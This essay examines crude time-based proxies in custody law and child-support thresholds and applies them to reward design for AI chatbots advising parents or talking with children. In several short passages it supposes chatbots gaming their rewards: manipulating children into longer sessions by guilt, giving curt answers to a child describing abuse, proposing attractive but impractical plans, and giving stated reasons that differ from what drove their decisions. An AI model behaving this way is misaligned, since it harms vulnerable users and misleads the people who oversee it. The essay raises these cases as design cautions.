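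Bartlett illustrates the alternative with some odd rulings. One New York court favoured a father for living with his parents for financial reasons, while another treated the same decision by a mother as irresponsible. The same two appeal judges took part in upholding both rulings. In South Dakota, a trial court gave custody of three children to their father, although nobody disputed that the mother was their primary caretaker and the custody evaluator had recommended her. The court relied on the father's more flexible working hours and on minor failings by the mother, such as missing three scheduled visits in twelve weeks.

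By contrast, Bartlett finds few appeals and fairly consistent results in five states that give priority to past care. She chose the other cases because they were odd, so they show what a vague standard permits, not how often such rulings occur. Inconsistencies are also harder to notice when there are few appeals. Still, a judge who had to start from past care would have needed a much better reason to rule against the mother in South Dakota.

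The psychologist Richard Warshak objects that hours do not measure the quality of a bond. In a passage that Bartlett quotes, he argues that the rule overlooks parents' "intangible, yet significant, contributions" to a child's well-being. A child may confide more in a parent who is home for ten hours a week than in one who is home for forty but spends most of them on the phone.

Bartlett replies that a court cannot measure quality either, and that a judge who tries will probably fall back on intuition. That is a good reason to prefer hours to a judge's impression, but it doesn't show that hours reflect the strength of the bond. Even Robert Kelly and Shawn Ward, whom Bartlett cites as advocates of the approach, wanted more research on whether direct caretaking is associated with secure attachment. The Institute's exception for mismatched attachments helps a child who is closer to the parent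 who did less caretaking, but a court can apply it only by judging the bond, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Warshak also objects, according to Psychology Today, that separation changes the circumstances. A mother who was at home all day may have to take a job, and a father who was content to leave the care to her may want to do more. In *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, Eleanor Maccoby considers the related problem that fathers tend to do more as children grow. She rejects having courts build in extra time for the father or review the arrangement every few years, because both would unsettle the child's life and courts are no better than parents at knowing what should change.

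The strongest political objection is that the rule is a disguised preference for mothers. Mnookin cites survey figures according to which American mothers spent about 13.5 hours a week on childcare in 2011 and fathers 7.3. Under the rule, a couple who matched those averages would split the child's time roughly 65/35. Maccoby concedes that this would be unfair to many fathers, whose main role had been to earn money, but points out that giving one parent more time means giving the other less.

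Mnookin, who would vote for the rule if he were a legislator, replies that it credits any father who did a large share of the care, and that its results will change as families change. He also thinks a mother's experience and a father's inexperience are relevant to who should look after the child. But he expects the rule to divide children's time much as courts and parents already do. If he is right, its main benefit would be more predictable results.

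Predictability depends on parents agreeing about the count, but they may disagree. In a survey of 94 parents going through custody evaluations, Mary Jean Dolan and Daniel Hynan found signs that the rule would give parents something new to fight over. Bartlett replies that such parents will fight anyway, and that it is better for them to fight about facts a court can establish.

The facts depend on which work counts, though. Suppose that in one week parent A does 35 hours of direct care and 15 of paid work, while parent B does 15 hours of care and 40 of paid work. Counting only care gives a 70/30 split in A's favour. If paid work that supports the child counts too, the totals are 50 and 55, and B is slightly ahead. This argument arose in West Virginia, whose law gave priority to past care from 2001. In West Virginia Courts' *The New "50/50" Law* (2022), the family court judge Jim Douglas describes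 disputes over which tasks counted and whether to look back one year or two. In 2021 the legislature gave more weight to "parenting functions", which cover more than caretaking and which Douglas calls "so-called male".

Between the two custody plans, the rule would favour Plan 1 no matter how much weight stability deserves, so it takes a side by the earlier test for proxies. Its defenders can accept this because they claim that courts will apply the rule more consistently, not that it finds the best home for every child.

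### Equal time and what the studies can show

In 2022 West Virginia replaced its past-care rule with a simpler presumption that splitting time 50/50 is best for the child (*West Virginia Code §48-9-102a*). A parent who disagrees must show that the presumption is more likely than not wrong. Even if the parent succeeds, the judge must give each parent as much time as the child's welfare allows. *West Virginia Code §48-9-206* applies the same presumption at the final hearing.

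The statute sets the 50% figure, so nobody has to reconstruct who bathed the child to arrive at it. Because the figure isn't based on anything about the family, only the exceptions account for the family's circumstances. Douglas lists more than a dozen grounds for departing from 50/50, including breastfeeding, unstable housing, unpaid child support, distance, the parents' daily schedules, their ability to cooperate and the reasonable preference of a 14-year-old. Douglas found no limit on how many years back the evidence could go. Parents determined to fight can therefore reopen most of the questions that judges ask under the best-interests standard.

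Douglas predicted that parents would file more claims of domestic violence and would trade custody for property, a practice he calls "kids for cars". He made these predictions within months of the law taking effect, when he had seen few cases under it. He also noticed that more cases seemed to be settling, and thought this might be because both sides now faced so many possible grounds and had so much to prove.

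Mnookin has long opposed presumptions of equal time. He concedes that equal time has advantages as a starting point for negotiation, because it leaves less room for tactics and doesn't penalise a parent who is afraid of losing in court. But sharing a child's week takes a lot of cooperation, and parents who need a judge usually can't cooperate. Australian judges seem to agree. After a 2006 reform encouraged shared time, they ordered equal time in only about 3% of litigated cases in the most recent period Mnookin cites, although parents negotiated it in 14–19%.

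Members of the public seem to hold both views at once. Bartlett cites research by Sanford Braver and colleagues in which people favoured a 50/50 split of time in principle but abandoned it when one parent had done much more of the care.

Supporters of equal time appeal to research on how children fare. In written testimony to a Kansas legislative committee, the psychologist Fabricius (2019) cited his own study, which linked overnight stays with each parent in infancy to long-term benefits for both relationships. *Can Reduced Child Support Make Joint Custody Bad for Children?* (Fernández Kranz, Roff and Sun, 2018) describes a summary of 60 studies, most of which found that children in joint custody did better emotionally and at school than other children of divorced parents.

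Most of those studies were small and compared families at a single point in time. Parents who choose joint custody may get on better, earn more or have been more involved before they separated, and few of the studies could rule out these differences as an explanation. Fathers who ask for joint custody are also more likely to be warm, steady parents, which is good for children. If their children do well, the main reason may be the parenting rather than the extra nights.

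Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing places with different laws, since a family doesn't choose its state's law the way it chooses its own arrangement. Two studies found that children who grew up in states with joint-custody laws later did worse in education and work. But those studies combined the children of separated parents with children whose parents stayed together, and the law could affect both groups. A third study separated the groups and found worse school results for children whose parents had stayed together and better results for children whose parents had separated.

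A judge cannot tell from these results what an extra night would do for one child. The comparisons between families mostly concern parents who agreed to share time, and the comparisons between laws measure effects on whole populations, but the judge is deciding a case in which two fit parents could not agree. A large, well-established average effect could still justify a starting point, but these results conflict even on the direction of the effect.

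### The 40% threshold

Canadian courts set child support from a table, based on the paying parent's income and the number of children. Under section 9 of the Federal Child Support Guidelines, they must use a different method once a parent has the child for at least 40% of the time over a year. They then consider the table amounts for both parents, the increased costs of sharing care, and the means and needs of everyone involved.

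The 40% threshold saves courts from examining every family's spending, because a parent who has the child for that long probably pays for more meals and a larger home. But the court's work gets harder once a parent crosses it. In *Contino v. Leonelli-Contino* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that reaching 40% does not automatically reduce the payment, and that no fixed formula replaces the table. The father had reached 40% after the mother took an evening course and asked him to have their son for an extra night each week. Setting the new amount was nearly as open a question as deciding a child's best interests, and four courts in turn set his monthly payment at $100, $688, about $400 and finally $500.

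The guidelines don't specify how to count the 40%. In one fortnight, for example, a father might have his child for one weekend, from Friday at 6 pm to Monday at 8 am, and on three separate school nights from 6 pm to 8 am. The weekend lasts 62 hours and the school nights 14 hours each, for a total of 104 hours. The last row of the table assumes that the child sleeps from 9 pm to 7 am and is at school from 8 am to 3 pm.

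| What the court counts | With the father | In the fortnight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Hours | 104 | 336 | 31% |
| Waking hours outside school | 44 | 126 | 35% |

The father passes the threshold if the court counts nights but misses it by a wide margin if it counts hours. He would need three more school nights to reach 40% of the hours. That would give him nine nights out of 14, and the mother would still have 57% of the hours with her five.

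The right way to count time depends on the purpose. Nights are a reasonable guide to whether a parent needs a spare bedroom, but waking hours are a better guide to how much the parent and child do together. Total hours depend heavily on which parent gets credit for the school day, when the child is with neither of them.

Judges have disagreed about the method too. In *Froom v. Froom* (2005), the majority in Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted a count in days, while a dissenting judge thought only the count in hours was accurate. Manitoba's Court of Appeal preferred counting in days, weeks or portions of them to counting in hours. But courts agree that they may not round up. In one Ontario case, a father with 39.6% of the time fell short by about a day and a half over the year, so section 9 did not apply.

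The dispute came up again in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *L.L. v. M.C.* (2013), about a six-year-old boy. The father counted nights and claimed more than 40% of the time, while the mother counted hours and said he had much less. In an ordinary fortnight, the father's method gave him 5 days out of 14, or 35.7%, and the mother's gave him 103.5 hours out of 336, or 30.8%. The judge counted hours because the order fixed exact handover times, and calculated that the father had the boy for 32.6% of 2013.

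Counting nights probably wouldn't have won the father the case. The two methods differed by 16.5 hours a fortnight. Over the 20 or so ordinary fortnights of a school year, that comes to about four percentage points, which would have left him below 37%. He had claimed more than 40% partly by including holidays, such as Easter and Chinese New Year, that the order gave to the mother.

Before the trial over the parenting schedule, the parents proposed an agreement that would have raised the father's share of time to 43% and ended his child support payments of $917 a month. The judge refused to approve it. At trial, he first took the father's wish for more time as a sincere interest in his son, but it became apparent that child support was a major consideration. The father accused the mother of limiting his time for the same reason. The judge then drew up a schedule without working out the percentages,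 so that the threshold could not influence it.

### Do parents aim for the line?

The incentive is easy to see in Wisconsin, where the line is at 25% of nights. *Shared Placement in Wisconsin* (Bartfeld, 2025) explains that a parent with one child normally pays 17% of income below that line. Above it, the court works out what each parent would owe the other in proportion to the child's time in each home, then raises both amounts by half to allow for the cost of running two homes. The parent who owes more pays the difference.

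For two parents who each earn $4,000 a month, the monthly payment is $680 if the child spends 91 nights a year with the paying parent and about $506 if the child spends 92. The extra night saves the paying parent about $174 a month, or nearly $2,100 a year. If the payment instead fell in a straight line from $680 at no nights to zero at an equal split, each extra night would save less than $4 a month.

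Nobody seems to have a strong reason for choosing any particular threshold. Wisconsin lowered its threshold from 30% to 25% in 2004. A consultant's memo for Georgia Courts (2024) found no economic evidence for a threshold of 90 days or any other number. Colorado dropped its threshold in March 2026, according to the commercial site divorce.law. Parents there used to get no credit for fewer than 93 nights a year, and now the payment changes continuously. A continuous scale removes the reason to fight over the 93rd night in particular, but it attaches a small amount of money to every night.

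If parents aim for a threshold, unusually many schedules should fall just above it and few just below. Wisconsin's change is a good test, because the cluster should have moved from 30% to 25% after 2004. A cluster alone would be weaker evidence, since a schedule of every other weekend plus some holidays may happen to fall near the threshold.

The best evidence here is less direct. Some American states require no child support under joint custody, and others require as much as if the mother had sole custody. Fernández Kranz and colleagues calculated how much a father would save under joint custody in each state, then compared this with survey data on families. They found that joint custody was more common where fathers saved more by it. A saving of 40% of the payment, compared with no saving, went with about 1.7 months less education for the children. Where fathers saved more, younger children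 also had worse attitudes to school, and children's health was worse.

The researchers suggest that the savings attract some fathers who care more about the money, and that their children lose time with mothers who would have looked after them better. The comparison assumes that states with large savings don't differ in other ways that affect children, which is hard to guarantee. The saving also leaves the mother with less money, although the researchers found little sign that this explained the results. Even so, the finding that money affects custody fits what the Ontario judge saw in one family. A court therefore cannot treat a father's request for more nights as good evidence of closeness to his child where those nights are worth thousands of dollars.

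### Conditions for accepting a proxy

These disputes suggest four conditions under which it is reasonable to use a crude count:

1. Someone has to decide, and waiting would itself be a decision.
2. The decider cannot verify the target directly at a reasonable cost.
3. People cannot easily change the count without also changing what it stands for.
4. Someone can notice and correct the mistakes.

The count must also be related to the target. Otherwise, a rule favouring the taller parent would qualify. Dividing the week needs no such test, because the hours are what the parents are sharing, not a proxy for something else.

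| Use of time | Decision due? | Target hard to verify? | Hard to manipulate? | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past care as evidence of a bond | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through exceptions |
| 40% threshold for child support | Yes | Only in part | No | Yes, for future payments |
| Past care as a reward for a chatbot's advice | No | Yes | No | Only by retraining |

Past care is a fairly good measure because most of it took place before either parent was thinking about court. It becomes less reliable once everyone knows the rule, because a parent who expects to separate could start doing more of the care a few months beforehand. A court should therefore look back over several years. Bartlett also cites a worry that counting care encourages "over-parenting", in which parents do more for a child than the child needs.

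The support threshold does worse because parents can show a court at least some of what they spend, and they can cross the threshold by moving a few nights without taking on much more of the cost. The table lists the threshold's errors as correctable because a court can change the payments later. But if a father sought extra nights to pay less, changing the payments would not give the child that time back. A legislature can reduce the damage by making payments change gradually with the number of nights instead of jumping at a threshold.

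The last row concerns a developer who rewards a chatbot for recommending that parents split time in the same ratio as past care. An LLM judge could check this easily, and raters would probably agree on whether an answer met the criterion. But a chatbot doesn't have to pick a plan, so it lacks a court's reason for using a crude measure. Parents could also change the advice by overstating their own hours, which the chatbot can't check. The chatbot would be more useful if it calculated the ratio, explained how a local court might use it, and pointed out what the ratio leaves out.

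### Session length and break reminders

Developers of AI products for children face the same three uses of time. A parent who allows an hour of screen time each evening is dividing the evening, so the hour needs no further justification as a measure. A company uses time as evidence when it treats long sessions as a sign that children like its product or are dependent on it. When a product reminds a child to take a break after a set period, time is the trigger.

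Session length is very weak evidence of whether a session helped the child. A child may spend fifty minutes with a chatbot because it is patiently explaining fractions, because it keeps wandering off the subject, or because the child is lonely. A two-minute session may mean that the chatbot solved the problem or that its answer was useless. To tell these cases apart, the developer can, for example, test what the child learned or ask the child and the parents.

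Using session length as a reward would be worse. A chatbot trained to lengthen sessions could learn to end each answer with another question or to make the child feel guilty about leaving. Rewarding short sessions isn't safe either, because the chatbot could learn to give curt answers to a child who is describing abuse. In both cases, training changes the count without improving what it is meant to measure, so the third condition fails. The first condition fails too, because no decision forces the developer to use session length as a reward.

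A break reminder is easier to defend. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires one at least every three hours during a continuing conversation with a user the operator knows is a minor. The reminder must also say that the chatbot is not human. The product has to either show the reminder or not, and it usually can't detect whether the child needs a break. An unnecessary reminder takes only a few seconds, and a child doing something useful can carry on.

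The reminder still depends on how the company counts time. Suppose a child talks to a chatbot for 2 hours and 50 minutes, stops for 10 minutes, then talks for another 2 hours and 50 minutes. If the company treats the pause as the end of the conversation, the child gets no reminder in 5 hours and 40 minutes of use. If it adds up the day's use, the reminder comes 10 minutes into the second sitting. As with nights and hours, whether the rule applies depends on the unit, and here the company whose product the rule restricts may choose it.

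Three hours is also no better founded than 90 days or 40%. But a company can test an interval much more easily than a legislature can test a custody rule. It could give some children a reminder after one hour and others after three, then find out whether the earlier reminder led them to stop, helped them sleep better or just annoyed them. It would need to measure these effects because a count of the reminders displayed would show only that the software worked.

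## Ways to decide without settling the value

A court can divide a child's time by counting hours, without deciding how much stability is worth. Writers on custody have also proposed that a court could forbid only serious harm, leave the choice to the parents, follow some other fixed rule, or toss a coin. A chatbot, unlike a judge, can also explain both plans and recommend neither.

### A floor against serious harm

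People who disagree about the value of a good school still mostly agree that a child should not live with a violent adult. A court can therefore enforce a minimum standard without deciding what would be best for the child. The American Law Institute's *Principles* take this approach when parents agree on a plan. The court should order that plan unless one parent did not agree knowingly and voluntarily or the plan would harm the child. In *Parents Know Best*, Jellum counted only two states that deferred to parents in this way. Most states treated an agreement as one factor among others, and most of the rest presumed that it was best for the child unless the judge found otherwise.

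A developer can build a similar floor by checking each answer for serious harm before scoring anything else. Averaging alone lets high scores on other criteria offset a low safety score. On a rubric like KID-Bench's, which averages five criteria, an answer that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else gets 4.2 and ranks above an answer that scores 4 on every criterion. If the developer first rejects every answer that scores below 3 for safety, only the second answer remains.

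Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of this idea in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* to label training data for legal questions. They compared two answers on one quality at a time, in a fixed order, and let the first difference decide. An answer that misreported the source documents lost to an accurate one, even if the accurate one was less complete.

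Deciding what belongs below the floor is difficult. Violence clearly does, but people disagree about a home where the parents shout or the child is often alone. A developer who adds another harm settles another question of value. Whether a home falls below the floor also depends on facts, and a chatbot usually hears from only one parent. A chatbot's mistake is less serious than a court's, though. If a parent describes violence that never happened, the chatbot may advise that parent to seek protection, but it cannot move the child.

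Neither Plan 1 nor Plan 2 puts the child in danger, so both pass and the parent still has to choose.

### Leaving the choice to the parents

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argued that the main function of divorce law is to give couples a framework for making their own arrangements. Formally, parents had little power to do so, because a court could reject their agreement about a child at once or change it years later.

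In practice, judges nearly always approved parents' agreements. In an English study that Mnookin and Kornhauser cite, courts changed the child's residence in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. Judges had little reason to look harder, because parents who agree don't volunteer damaging information about each other and the best-interests standard doesn't specify when to overrule them.

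Mnookin and Kornhauser thought the law should give parents this power openly. An agreement spares the family an adversarial hearing and the risk of an all-or-nothing ruling. *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?* extends the argument by comparing separated parents with married ones. American courts refuse to hear disputes between married parents about how to raise their children. If the parents in the example had stayed together and argued about the two schools, no judge would have chosen for them.

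Emery and Emery see little reason to treat separated parents so differently. They propose that courts accept whatever the parents agree on, unless there is concern about abuse or neglect. They would also have courts turn away minor disputes, such as those about after-school activities.

There is good evidence that parents can often agree. In one trial, researchers recruited families who had just filed for a custody hearing and randomly assigned them to mediation or continued litigation. A judge had to decide 72% of the litigated cases but only 11% of the mediated ones. In a study that followed randomly assigned families for twelve years, parents who lived apart from their children stayed more involved with them if they had mediated rather than litigated.

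However, high settlement rates don't prove that parents chose freely. In San Francisco, mediators could make a recommendation to the judge if the parents didn't settle, and they typically told the parents in advance what it would be. One judge there had been hearing between five and fifteen custody cases a day, and heard five in the whole following year. In Los Angeles, where mediation was confidential, 55% of parents settled. Emery and Emery prefer confidential mediation.

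Parents who bargain can also invent a plan that nobody has put before the court. Suppose the child stays with parent A until the end of primary school, then moves to parent B and the better school. If this staged plan scores 7 for stability and 8 for opportunity, its total is 8 − w, which beats Plan 1's 5 + 3w and Plan 2's 9 − 4w whenever w is between 1/3 and 3/4. A parent who puts w at 0.7 and one who puts it at 0.4 would both prefer the staged plan, even though they still disagree about how much stability matters.

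Parent B takes a risk by waiting, though. Emery and Emery point out that courts generally won't enforce a contract that promises more time later, so a careful lawyer would tell parent B to fight for as much time as possible now. They want courts to enforce these contracts.

The child is not a party to any of these bargains, and one parent may give way because of money or fear. Sometimes the parents reach no agreement for a court to defer to. Emery (2014) describes a couple, Jeremy and Justine, who disagree about moving to the West Coast, where the children could get to know more of their family. Justine tells Jeremy that he can go without the children, Jeremy replies that he is taking them, and the argument ends in threats of legal action.

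A chatbot that defers to its user takes one parent's side. It could do more good by suggesting plans that both parents might accept. A developer could reward this with two reward models, one with w set to 0.7 and the other with w set to 0.4. A suggestion would earn a reward only if the first model scored it above Plan 1 and the second scored it above Plan 2. The staged plan passes, with 7.3 against 7.1 for Plan 1 on the first model and 7.6 against 7.4 for Plan 2 on the second. Raters would still need to check that each plan was practical, or the chatbot could learn to suggest attractive plans that no family could carry out.

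### Following a rule

When parents can't agree, a judge can apply a rule instead of weighing the child's interests, such as dividing the child's time according to how much care each parent gave in the past. Schneider doubted that anyone could write clear rules that would be fair to families that differ so much. Whether judges follow the rules they have is a separate question.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave real judges an appeal to decide, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. Judges upheld the original decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, they discussed the precedent and policy but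 did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the same experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The same was true of law students who had taken part. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

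In a later experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters*) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a case about a car accident. Some had to apply a fixed rule and others an open standard. Sympathy had no effect this time, and the experiment found at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did.

One reason may be that judges kept to a familiar rule even when they were free to depart from it. The standard required them to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. *Law Matters* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a short account of the same experiment, reports that judges given this standard tended to follow the older rule and apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred.

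Eric Posner described a similar test of AI models in a lecture in April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges were inconsistent about which state's law applied and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner was not sure this was a strength. He asked his audience whether they would want law students, who also apply rules rigidly, as judges.

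A developer who writes a clear rule can therefore expect a model to apply it more reliably than some judges would. Without a clear rule, the model may still be inconsistent. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions. A model might calculate a 70/30 split of a child's time correctly and still give erratic answers when told to do what is best for the child.

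American federal courts combine rules and discretion when they sentence criminals. Sentencing guidelines set a range of months based on the offence and the defendant's record. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2005, judges have had to consider that range but may depart from it if they explain why. A chatbot could similarly start from a rule about past care and, if it departs from the rule, name the fact that justifies doing so.

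However, the explanations may not be reliable. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment gave reasons that omitted the facts that seem to have influenced them, and Posner warns that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. A developer would need to check the explanations with tests like the one that changed the parents' names.

A rule based on past care favours Plan 1, but one based on school quality would favour Plan 2, so the developer who picks the rule decides the matter for every family that asks. The local court's rule matters most to a parent because it affects what will happen if they go to court.

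### Tossing a coin

*Divorce Child Custody Disputes* (1987) argues that a legislature can have custody disputes settled automatically without settling them arbitrarily, and looks for standards that avoid both discretion and chance. The social theorist Jon Elster preferred chance. He argued for it in *Solomonic Judgments: Against the Best Interest of the Child* (1987) and again in a pair of lectures, *Taming Chance* (1987). The idea came from Karl Moene, who suggested at a seminar in Oslo that a coin flip might resolve custody disputes.

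Elster agrees with Mnookin that it is usually indeterminate which parent would be better for the child, unless neglect, abuse or a psychiatric disorder makes one parent clearly unfit. If there is no reason to prefer either parent, a court might as well choose at random.

Elster's main argument would work even if one parent were better and a court could find out which. During the inquiry, each parent collects evidence against the other. Elster argues that the growing hostility has a devastating effect on the child, so "trying to decide in the child's best interest" may itself be against the child's interest. A coin toss would avoid what he calls "process damage". He sets aside the burden on the parents and the courts, which he thinks should not stop anyone from doing what is best for the child.

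Suppose the correct w is 0.7, so that Plan 1 scores 0.9 points higher. A coin flip picks the better plan half the time. If a court picks it 70% of the time, its inquiry improves the child's expected result by 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18 points. The child is better off with the coin flip if the litigation does more than 0.18 points of harm. If parent B were violent, the gap between the plans would be 5.8 points, using the scores from the earlier example. The same inquiry would then improve the expected result by 1.16 points and could justify much more disruption.

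A court could use another arbitrary test, such as choosing the taller parent. Elster prefers a coin toss because it is simple and works in every case. Tests based on people's characteristics can also encourage them to waste effort changing those characteristics, or favour people who already have other advantages.

Elster expects people to resist such methods because they want reasons to determine their decisions, even when reasons can't. He describes an "addiction to reason", in which a court keeps looking for differences between the parents until it finds one, by which time the search has done the child more harm than the discovery was worth.

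Elster quotes a complaint, from an article by David Chambers, that deciding custody by a coin toss is "callous, an evasion of responsibilities". He has more sympathy with Joseph Goldstein, Anna Freud and Albert Solnit, who wrote that "simplicity is the ultimate sophistication in deciding a child's placement". Elster thinks parents have a right to equal concern and respect, which a fair coin gives them, but not to a detailed comparison of their merits.

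The effect on incentives is a more serious problem than callousness. Elster discusses a warning by the law professor John Coons that if courts could impose compromises, more cases would seem close, because ruling against a decent person is unpleasant. A judge allowed to toss a coin would face the same temptation. More parents might also go to court, since a parent with a weak claim would have an even chance of winning. The court would still have to investigate whether either home was dangerous before tossing the coin, so the child would go through part of the inquiry.

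Elster asserts in the lectures that litigation is harmful, but he doesn't measure the harm. The long-term study of mediation supports him to some extent, because it suggests that how parents resolve a dispute affects the family for years. But the study compared litigation with an attempt to reach agreement, not with a coin toss, and a parent who loses custody on a coin toss may be as bitter as one who loses it in court.

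The argument that the process of deciding does harm is much weaker for a chatbot, which can compare two plans in seconds without setting the parents against each other. A random recommendation wouldn't settle the dispute either, because a parent who disliked it could ask again. A coin toss ends a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand to accept the result. Elster mentions divorcing couples who might do this, and a chatbot could suggest it to parents who find both plans acceptable and just want to stop arguing. Posner would leave even the coin toss to people. Of a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

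### Letting raters' preferences set the odds

A developer can also use raters' preferences to decide how often a chatbot recommends each plan. The simplest way is to pick a rater at random and follow that rater's first choice. If 60 of 100 raters prefer Plan 1, the chatbot recommends it 60% of the time. Elster discusses this method for elections under the name "lottery voting". Nobody can gain by misreporting a preference under this method, whereas the 60 raters could when the reward model followed the Borda count. But an extreme view sometimes wins, so a developer would need to apply the floor against serious harm first.

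A maximal lottery uses the raters' comparisons between every pair of plans. Adding a third plan, a shared week in which the child spends equal time in both homes, shows how it differs. Suppose 100 raters rank the three plans as follows.

| Raters | Main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Stability | Plan 1 | Shared week | Plan 2 |
| 35 | Schooling | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | Shared week |
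| 25 | Time with both parents | Shared week | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |

Raters prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1 by 60 to 40, Plan 1 to the shared week by 75 to 25, and the shared week to Plan 2 by 65 to 35. Whichever plan the developer chooses, most raters prefer another. This cycle can arise only if raters differ about more than w. If they all scored the plans on stability and opportunity alone, the majority would always agree with the rater whose w was in the middle, and that rater's ranking has no cycle.

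A maximal lottery gives each plan a probability so that no other plan would beat the lottery's choice on average. In this example the probabilities are 30% for Plan 1, 50% for Plan 2 and 20% for the shared week. To check this, suppose someone proposes replacing the lottery with Plan 1. Half the time the lottery would have drawn Plan 2, which beats Plan 1 by 20 votes. A fifth of the time it would have drawn the shared week, which loses to Plan 1 by 50 votes. Plan 1's average margin is therefore

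−0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 0

so switching to Plan 1 gains nothing. The margins for the other two plans are also zero.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule for training language models on human preferences. An ordinary reward model would follow the Borda count, which ranks plans by their average win rate. It would always put Plan 1 first, with an average of 57.5%, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer Plan 2.

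Elster would toss a coin when there is no good reason to prefer either parent, whereas a maximal lottery is random only when majorities form a cycle or tie. If one plan beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, even if it wins by 51 votes to 49. With the original sixty and forty raters, the chatbot would recommend Plan 1 every time. This improves on the Borda count because adding a worse copy of Plan 2 to the list would no longer change the winner, but the forty raters would have no influence.

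In his discussion of legislatures, Elster suggests that an assembly caught in a cycle has, for practical purposes, no preference and might as well choose a motion at random. That is reasonable for an assembly that has to pass something, but a chatbot doesn't have to choose.

### Explaining both plans without ranking them

A chatbot can give the case for each plan and leave the choice to the parent, but an ordinary reward model may not reward this. Franzone and colleagues tested a related skill by training models to prefer an answer that says the evidence is insufficient.

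Researchers started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answered it. They gave each question to four language models along with ten passages. In half the versions, one of the passages contained the answer. In the other half, they had removed that passage and everything else on its topic. They had another model label the 2,400 answers, then formed 1,220 pairs in which one answer was better. When the necessary passage was missing, an answer that declined for lack of evidence always counted as better than an attempt to answer.

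Franzone and colleagues then used these pairs to train models through direct preference optimization. This method trains the language model itself to assign a higher probability to the preferred answer, without a separate reward model. The best mix of training data improved accuracy at picking the better answer by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mostly on Victorian criminal law also improved on American legal questions, with a gain of 16.2 points on a test about housing statutes.

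The length of an answer could have distorted these results. The usual method scores an answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers the total. If each word lowers it by half a point, a 20-word refusal scores −10 and a 200-word answer scores −100, so the refusal scores higher whatever the passages contain. Franzone and colleagues therefore divided the total by the answer's length on their legal test, and found that balancing the lengths in the training data substantially improved the results. A developer who rewards a chatbot for declining to rank plans should also check whether length is distorting the scores.

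Their models learn to notice missing evidence, which is a different problem from a conflict of values. If a parent described both custody plans completely and a chatbot replied that it needed more information, the parent would go looking for facts that could not settle the matter.

A developer could adapt the method by writing each custody case in several versions:

- The new school scores 9 for opportunity, so the better plan depends on w. The preferred answer explains the trade-off.
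- The new school scores only 6. Plan 2's total is then 6 − w, and Plan 1 wins at every weight above 0.25. The preferred answer recommends Plan 1.
- The parent has not mentioned how far away the new school is. The preferred answer asks.

Because the versions look alike, a chatbot could not earn a high reward by always refusing or always choosing. Raters would have to agree on which version calls for a refusal and which for a choice, and a reward model that predicts the spread of their scores could help find cases where they disagree. Nobody has tested this design on custody advice.

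### When a parent needs an answer

When one plan is better under every defensible weighting, refusing to rank the plans fails the parent. A parent who asks about the school that scores 6 should hear that staying put looks better. It would be wrong to present that choice as evenly balanced, even if doing so sounded polite and cautious.

It can also fail when a delay would decide the matter. If the child stays with parent A until someone asks the court for a change, an undecided parent B has in effect accepted Plan 1. A careful account of both sides may even make the delay more likely. Elster describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people could take one of two apartments or keep looking and risk losing both. They apparently cared more about having a clear-cut choice than about getting a good apartment. More of them kept looking when both apartments were good but one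 was cheaper and the other closer to campus than when both were fairly poor but one was better in both respects.

Suppose parent B has a hearing on Friday and must tell the court which plan they want. By then the chatbot should have checked for danger, explained how the local court usually decides and suggested the staged plan. If parent A has rejected that plan, repeating the arguments for Plans 1 and 2 won't help much. The chatbot can instead ask parent B how much better the new school would have to be to justify the move, and then say which plan follows from the answer. It should say that the recommendation depends on parent B's view of what the child needs, and that parent A might reasonably conclude the opposite.

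A system that issues rulings has less freedom. Suttle reports that the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitration service in 2026 in which the AI leads and a person reviews and validates its output. If a service like this did not choose between Plans 1 and 2, the reviewer would have to decide the case, which takes more time and evidence than checking a draft. If it always produced a firm ruling, the reviewer might approve Plan 1 without realizing that the case for Plan 2 was equally good.
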